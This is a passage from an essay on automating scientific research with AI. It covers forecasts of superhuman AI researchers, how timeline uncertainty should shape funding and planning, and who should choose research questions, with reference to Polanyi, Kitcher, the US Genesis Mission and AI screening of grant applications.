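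A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspects that AI capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately check it against measures such as revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith's partial reply is that companies also want AI to do other work that is hard to judge, such as designing products, so they have a strong incentive to solve the problem. But they might solve it too late, which makes it risky to postpone human work on alignment.

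### Forecasts of automated researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

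Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the near-doubling in the company's pace, and Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They used several methods to estimate the arrival date:

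| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company and METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Still, OpenAI's target of March 2028 for its own automated researcher is fairly close to these dates.

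The group's forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, an update at the end of December 2025 pushed the forecast for superintelligence back about three years, to 2034. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed their dates only slightly. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a funder who had reorganised a five-year programme after each update would have made little progress.

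Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubled the rate of scientific progress. Ord's forecast is much broader, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord made it before METR's report and might now choose earlier dates. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that much depends on whether AI progress mainly requires steady improvement, which current models may manage, or rare creative ideas.

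### If the forecasts are wrong

Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive affects long projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord saw a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, which reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. Writing the book is still the best choice if, without that risk, it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick alternative. If the chance were 70%, the book would keep only 30% of its value and would have to be more than three times as valuable as the alternative. Many long projects would fail that test, but a few, such as founding a research field, might still pass.

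The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* recommends considering both how likely early and late AI arrival are and how much a given effort would achieve in each case. If AI safety research is three times as useful when AI arrives early, perhaps because few people have worked on it yet, a 20% chance of early arrival counts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. Early arrival then deserves about 43% of the weight in planning (0.6 out of 1.4) instead of 20%.

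The right advice also depends on the kind of work:

| Work to start now | If automated researchers arrive in 2027 | If they arrive in the late 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| A search for drug candidates by hand | AI soon overtakes it | Patients could benefit for years before AI takes over |
| Long trials and careful measurements | AI has data to analyse sooner | People use the data in the meantime |
| Training new specialists | Most qualify too late, so existing experts check the results | They do a decade of research and can then judge AI's work |
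| Tests of whether AI is trustworthy | People need them at once | Many need redoing for new kinds of AI |

A funder who counts on capable research AI arriving in 2027 and is wrong could lose ten years of drug research and a generation of specialists. That loss would be serious, but the funder would notice the mistake after a year or two and could start again. If the funder instead plans for the late 2030s and the AI arrives sooner, there may be no adequate tests of its trustworthiness when people need them, and the funder might not get a second chance. The sensible course is to develop the tests early while continuing to train people and run long experiments. The easiest work to postpone is work that AI will soon do with little effort, that people can check easily and that nobody urgently needs, such as many of the obscure Erdős problems.

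## Who decides which questions are pursued

Postponing a research question can harm the people who need its answer, and they rarely have a say in the decision. Philosophers debated who should choose research questions long before AI could propose any.

### Scientists or citizens

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argues that scientists should choose their own questions. He compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Few pieces will fit together if each helper takes a separate share, so the helpers should work on the same puzzle in sight of each other, where each new piece shows somebody else what to try next. A manager who directed every move would limit the team to what one person can see. Scientists coordinate in the same way when they read each other's results and choose their own next problems. Polanyi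 calls this mutual adjustment.

No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge some neighbouring fields. Polanyi thinks these overlapping judgements create similar standards from astronomy to medicine, so funders who follow scientific opinion will move money to where it achieves most.

Polanyi considered planning by anyone else hopeless: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. That summer, a government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that universities should take up. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. Its main recommendation, a strong school of analytical chemistry, never reached Polanyi's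 university department through official channels.

The best objection is that scientists can adjust well to each other and still neglect important questions. Biologists, for example, have kept studying the same familiar genes without any planner telling them to. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but he accepts this in order to keep out cranks. Márta Fehér raises a political objection, asking why a state would pay for science and give up any say in it. Polanyi's answer is that states also pay judges without telling them how to rule. But judges apply laws that legislators wrote, whereas Polanyi's scientists set the standards for judging their own work.

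AI creates two further difficulties for Polanyi's argument. Mutual adjustment requires scientists to see what others have done, which gets harder as results appear faster than scientists can read them. And if most scientists ask similar models what to study next, those models could have some of the influence of a central planner, even though nobody intended this.

Philip Kitcher gives citizens a larger role. He considers science well ordered if it pursues the questions that citizens would choose after ideal deliberation. They would represent the full range of people's needs, learn from experts what research might achieve, and listen to each other before deciding. A poll, by contrast, records what people want before they have done this. Kitcher uses the ideal as a standard for judging a research agenda, so the deliberation doesn't need to take place.

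The main weakness of this standard is that nobody can observe what ideal citizens would choose, so a minister, a company and a patients' group can each claim that those citizens would choose its agenda. The standard is more useful for identifying clear failures. For example, it is hard to believe that well-informed citizens of all countries would spend as little as the world does on diseases that mainly affect the poor.

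### Where AI moves the choice

Polanyi set aside industrial and government laboratories, but these are where much of the AI for science comes from. People outside the research community can now influence an agenda at several points:

| Who has influence | What they can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of models and compute | Which problems get a large search | OpenAI's choice of about 4,000 mathematics problems |
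| Writers of instructions and scores | What the search counts as a good question or answer | The sentence about the research area in Fujimura's instructions |
| Owners of laboratories | Which hypotheses anyone tests | The goal and starting materials of the spinel campaign |
| Operators of filters | Which proposals and results people see | A shared tool for ranking new papers |

AI companies have mostly demonstrated their models on famous problems, such as 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis. These are a fair test, because nobody can accuse the company of picking something easy, and they make good publicity. But a problem makes a good showcase when many people know it is hard, and that has little to do with whether anyone needs the answer. For example, a neglected question about a crop disease would make poor publicity even if the answer fed a million people.

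### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) set out how officials would choose its problems:

1. Within 60 days, the energy secretary lists at least 20 challenges in areas that include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and quantum information.
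2. The president's science adviser reviews the list and works with other federal agencies to expand it.
3. The agencies use a shared AI platform to work on the challenges.
4. Every year, the secretary updates the list to reflect progress, national needs and the administration's research priorities.

The order doesn't require anyone to consult the public or a panel of independent scientists, though officials were free to do so.

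The US Department of Energy published 26 challenges for its Genesis Mission in February 2026. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, finds that they largely came from existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. Ten of the challenges concern nuclear systems, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. The department's own document, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, justifies each choice mainly by the data, equipment and expertise that the department already has. For example, the department has more than 30 years of operating data on which to train a model for cleaning up nuclear waste, which will cost it an estimated $540 billion.

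Building on existing strengths is sensible up to a point, but under Peirce's rule new money would go mainly to new fields. IFP reports that most of the early Genesis money came from the department's ordinary budget, so the programme may have relabelled some work that would have happened anyway.

People chose the challenges, but suitability for AI was one of their criteria. The order specifies problems that the mission has the potential to address. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws". This means that a model gets better at the problem as the model grows and trains on more data. Gil added that teams with such problems should get much more compute, data and expertise. An important problem with little data would therefore be at a disadvantage.

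In July 2026, the Genesis Mission grew to more than 15 agencies and over $5 billion in commitments. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists new challenges, including chronic disease, childhood cancer and veterans' health. The historian Patrick McCray compared President Trump's letter to his science adviser with the one President Roosevelt wrote near the end of the Second World War, and said that Trump's had much less about fighting disease (Riddle, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, 2026). The July list suggests that the programme has since moved closer to Roosevelt's aims.

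Scientists still choose specific questions within the challenges, because they write the proposals. The programme had funded 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Genesis may also have made some scientists bolder. Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told Zhang that new approaches can be risky for a career and that the programme had helped colleagues explore less obvious uses of AI.

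The questions that went unfunded are harder to identify. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that the federal programme behind one of his grants was ending. He won Genesis money instead, but told Riddle he was fortunate because his laboratory already developed AI for designing genomes. A researcher studying similar organisms without AI might have had nowhere to apply.

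The administration's 2027 budget request shows the same pattern. It would cut the energy department's modelling of the Earth and environment by 76% and focus what remained on AI and Genesis, AIP reports. It would also cut the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in most fields, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. But Congress decides the budget, and Senate appropriators have proposed a modest increase for the foundation. The administration might have sought these cuts even without Genesis. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the programme, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

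IFP wants the department to pick far fewer challenges, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It also wants the department to keep funding ideas that scientists propose themselves, since small, early investments contributed to both CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold. The two recommendations are compatible if officials choose questions only where they want a particular result and leave the other questions to something like Polanyi's mutual adjustment.

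Ministers fund Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has paid teams to build AI scientists. They leave most decisions to its programme directors, who are specialists with a few years to develop an area they believe in. This protects unusual ideas from committees, but it also makes the agenda depend heavily on whom ARIA hires. Parliament exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use the act to find out how it chose.

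### AI in funding decisions

Funders have turned to AI partly because applicants did so first. Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, reports increases from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships. RoRI thinks AI played a significant part but accepts that there could be other causes.

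Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants has halved. An application's average chance of success has therefore fallen by more than 70%.

The La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona already uses AI to reject proposals. Its system combines three algorithms trained on past applications. In one biomedical call, it flagged about one in six applications as unlikely to succeed, and two people checked each rejection, according to Science|Business. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round the foundation rejected 76 proposals at this stage, sent the other 638 to specialists, and funded 34 of those.

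The screening saved reviewers about 11% of their reading. La Caixa says it removes only proposals with no chance, but these figures are not enough to tell whether that is true. If the foundation had discarded 76 of the 714 proposals at random, it would have lost three or four of the best 34 on average, but it would still have funded 34 projects that looked good, so nobody would have noticed the loss.

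La Caixa could settle much of the doubt by sending all 714 proposals to specialists for one round, without telling them which ones the AI had flagged. If the AI were no better than chance, there would be only about a 2% probability that none of the 76 flagged proposals would be among the 34 winners. The current checkers can't provide this evidence because they see only flagged proposals, so they know what the AI concluded.

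Even if an audit found no problems, it would show only that the AI agrees with the specialists. A system trained on past winners learns the foundation's past preferences, so it could reject an unusual question for the same reasons reviewers would. Using it to save time is reasonable, but it would be poor at finding neglected research.

Matching reviewers' scores is also a modest target, because reviewers agree little with each other. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. Language models have done no better so far. In a small test on an old funding call, their scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores and 0.34 with each other, so the models partly shared opinions that the experts didn't hold. The best model used only titles and summaries, which suggests that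 it wasn't judging the details of the research.

UKRI is moving more cautiously. It says it plans to start with a retrospective trial, in which AI assesses proposals that people have already judged, and to test a system that gives explicit weights to excellence and to the aims of each programme. It has also funded a separate project to test AI as a first filter, an extra reviewer, a summariser of other reviews and a set of specialist scorers. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the team aimed to report by October 2026. No applicant can lose a grant because of a retrospective trial, but such trials have the same limitation as La Caixa's figures, since a model could match past panels exactly and repeat all their mistakes.

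Funders might use AI to suggest topics as well as to judge applications. Gu and Krenn, who built SciMuse, think national funding agencies may find such systems useful. Suggesting topics would have a much larger effect than screening applications, because researchers may not apply at all if the funder never lists their question.

### Whether cheap agents spread the choice

Cheap agents could let far more people pursue their own questions. Fujimura's agent produced papers on one laptop, and hobbyists have solved forgotten Erdős problems with public models. A hospital in a poor country could ask an agent to analyse its records on a local disease without first persuading a foreign laboratory to take an interest.

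Suppose an attempt at a question costs $300, a small group has $3,000 and a company has $30 million. The group can make 10 attempts and the company 100,000. If the price falls to $30, the group can make 100 attempts and the company a million. The group can now pursue a question that typically takes 50 attempts, so it has more freedom to choose what to work on. But the company can still make 10,000 times as many attempts, so it will usually be first to answer a question they both pursue.

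Lower prices therefore help small groups most with questions that nobody else is pursuing. They help less if larger groups watch for promising questions and take them over, as Terence Tao fears is happening in mathematics. Lower prices also don't give people access to the best models. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a model it had not released, so outsiders couldn't pay to have it work on problems they chose.

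Compute is scarce even for rich institutions. Gil described a "massive" gap between the compute American laboratories and universities could use and what they have. IFP contrasts the government's resources with the more than $100 billion industry has invested in new data centres. The energy department has therefore signed initial agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. IFP says partners are expected to contribute compute, AI tokens or expertise in return for access to government data and facilities. The executive order gives these companies no vote on the challenges, but because the programme depends on their models, its researchers will find it easier to study whatever those models do well.

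The need for physical experiments is the biggest obstacle to letting more people choose research questions. An agent can propose a treatment for a crop disease almost anywhere, but testing it requires a field, seeds and a growing season. The Genesis platform will include robotic laboratories, but the order requires strict vetting of users and compliance with export controls, which may keep out many foreign researchers. Cheap agents will therefore probably give many more people a choice of questions in mathematics and data analysis, but will have much less effect in fields where a few institutions own the equipment.

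### Letting people set the values

One compromise is for people to decide what matters and for AI to choose the questions that best serve those values. Khosrowi calls this the conditioning view and raises four objections to it.

The most important reason to keep people involved in choosing questions is that they often discover their values during research. When engineers began building machine-learning systems, few thought about whether an algorithm might treat groups of people unfairly or whether anyone could explain its decisions. These issues emerged from the research and then became research topics. People could not have given an AI system the right priorities at the start, because they did not yet know what they would care about.

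Suppose a team searching for a battery electrolyte tells an AI system to weight conductivity at 70% and cost at 30%. The system compares a sulfide with an oxide, each scored out of 10. Later, the team finds that the sulfide gives off toxic gas in humid air and decides that safety matters too.

| | Sulfide | Oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity | 9 | 5 |
| Low cost | 6 | 7 |
| Safety in humid air | 2 | 9 |
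| Total with the first weights (70% conductivity, 30% cost) | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Total with the later weights (40% conductivity, 20% cost, 40% safety) | 5.6 | 7.0 |

The AI system followed its instructions correctly and would have spent the budget on the wrong material.

People can set values more than once. The team could review its weights every month, or the system could stop and ask whenever it found something the weights didn't cover. This answers much of the objection, but people would have to follow the research closely enough to notice when their priorities should change, which takes the attention they had hoped to save. They would also have to let the system report surprises. In the spinel campaign, the agents' instructions led them to treat a promising impurity as a defect.

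Khosrowi's second objection is that AI recommendations contain values that nobody chose, such as a preference for topics that attract money. People can look for these preferences by changing one part of a request at a time. If they ask for cheap treatments instead of profitable ones and get the same list, something other than that criterion is determining the list. Khosrowi recommends such studies, but they can reveal only preferences that someone thinks to test for.

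The third objection is that a scientist who needs papers or grants will be tempted to accept a promising suggestion from an AI without asking what values lie behind it. It is unclear what institution could prevent this. A funder could ask applicants to explain why they rejected the next two suggestions on the AI's list, which would help a little, but an AI agent could write the explanation.

The fourth objection, that existing systems don't let users specify their values, is weaker now than when it was made. Users can now describe their priorities to a language model in plain language. This can change the answer completely, as it did when Anna Pertl told Co-Scientist about the limits of a doctorate. Khosrowi already treats Co-Scientist as a possible exception, but warns that its many rounds of internal debate could introduce other values that the user can't see.

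The compromise therefore works best for short projects with familiar goals, such as finding a cheaper catalyst for a known reaction, and worst for long programmes in new fields, where people have the most to learn about what they want.

### Bad judgement and lack of authority

People who want humans to choose research questions often argue that AI judges values badly. Khosrowi gives some reasons to believe this. Papers seldom state the values behind them, and a system that learns from past research may not foresee a major change in what people care about.

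Researchers could test this claim before a citizens' panel meets by giving an AI system the members' initial opinions and the evidence they will hear, then asking it to predict which research they will support at the end. If its predictions were accurate for many panels on different subjects, the claim would be much harder to defend.

The second claim is that people should decide which questions are significant, however well AI can predict their decisions. An accurate poll doesn't make an election unnecessary, because voters have a right to choose and not just an interest in getting the result they would have chosen. On this view, a perfect simulation of Kitcher's ideal citizens could advise a government but couldn't replace actual citizens' consent. Improvements in AI wouldn't refute this claim, because it rests on people's right to decide rather than on limits to what AI can do.

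*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* points out that a tree doesn't prioritise climate research, and argues that what we count as an important problem reflects human values. That is true, but it doesn't by itself show that people should choose the questions. A person's values also determine what counts as a good route home, and most people happily let software choose one. The argument still needs to show that choosing research is more like voting than like choosing a route.

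The comparison with voting seems right for broad priorities, because deciding whether to spend public money on cancer or fusion means weighing some people's interests against other people's. The comparison with navigation is better for choosing which composition to try next in a furnace. Most research questions fall somewhere in between, so it matters that an agent's small choices can add up to a large one.

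Khosrowi argues that if science aims only at knowledge, and machines find more of it than people do, then perhaps machines should set research agendas as far as possible. But if science aims at knowledge that matters to people, and people work out what matters as they go, then people have to stay heavily involved.

Neither claim settles which people should decide. Someone could accept that people should decide what is significant and still leave the decision to an energy secretary, a company's head of research or a panel of patients, which would exclude nearly everyone else.

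### Ways to share the choice

Several arrangements could give more people a say or protect questions that the usual process overlooks. Each one addresses a different problem:

| Arrangement | What it could fix | Main cost | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of money or compute for neglected questions | Crowding around familiar, data-rich topics | Some neglected questions deserve neglect | Who decides what counts as neglected |
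| Lottery among good proposals | Reviewers' habits and false precision | Some better proposals lose to worse ones | Questions that nobody proposes |
| Public register of AI-generated hypotheses | Duplicated work and unseen failures | More to read | Which hypotheses deserve a test |
| Citizen panels | Priorities that ignore people's needs | Members' time, and expert help | Detailed scientific choices |
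| Public compute | Dependence on companies | Very large sums of money | Who gets to use it |
| Disclosure of how problems were chosen | Hidden selection | Some paperwork and lost secrecy | The choice itself |

A reserved share would revive the Royal Society's attempt to list neglected subjects, which failed badly in Polanyi's account. That committee relied on its members' opinions, but biologists can now produce a more specific list by comparing how often a gene appears in genome-wide results with how many papers discuss it. Five per cent of the money committed to Genesis would be $250 million, enough to make reagents for many neglected genes and find out whether neglecting them was a mistake. Such a list would be much harder to produce in fields without comparable data, which may have the most neglected questions.

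The low agreement between reviewers is the best argument for awarding grants by lottery. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the average scores of two separate panels of three reviewers have a correlation of only about 0.43. Raising that to 0.8 would take 16 reviewers per proposal, more than any funder can recruit when good reviewers are hard to find. A funder could instead reject the clearly weak proposals, fund the few outstanding ones and draw lots for the rest, as some already do. AI creates a new problem, because an applicant whose agent writes ten acceptable proposals would get ten entries in the draw. A lottery therefore needs to limit entries per person.

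A public register would show scientists what AI systems have already proposed and the results of any tests. It could also record forecasts before anyone acts on them, which would help researchers measure whether a recommender predicts research or influences it. But an open register could cause the kind of rush that Tao describes. A company might also register a million hypotheses and later claim credit for the ones that turned out to be true. Giving no credit for untested entries would remove most of the incentive to do this.

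Citizen panels come closest to Kitcher's ideal, but they can make only a few decisions. A panel of thirty people meeting for four days takes 120 person-days, not counting the experts who advise them. That is a reasonable amount of time for setting the priorities of a $5 billion programme, but far too much for choosing among an agent's 15 candidate questions. The Genesis Mission's yearly update would be a natural place to try a panel, since officials have to revise its list of challenges anyway. The panel could rank broad challenges and leave scientists to form the questions. Officials would need to promise to follow the ranking or explain publicly why they hadn't, because otherwise members would have little reason to spend four days on it.

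Public compute, the most expensive arrangement, would make researchers less dependent on companies, but somebody would still have to decide who could use it. If officials gave it only to projects that fitted a government list, ministers rather than companies would choose the questions. Reserving part of it for any competent proposal, whatever the topic, would help small groups more and be closer to what Polanyi wanted.

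Disclosure is the easiest place to start. A company or funder could publish who chose the problems, how many it considered, what instructions and scores the AI system used, and how many attempts failed. Readers can put OpenAI's mathematics results in proportion only because they know roughly how many problems its model attempted. In its document, the energy department justifies the 26 challenges it selected but doesn't list the candidates it turned down. Publishing those would take almost no effort, except where they involve secret nuclear work, and would let scientists and citizens argue about specific omissions.
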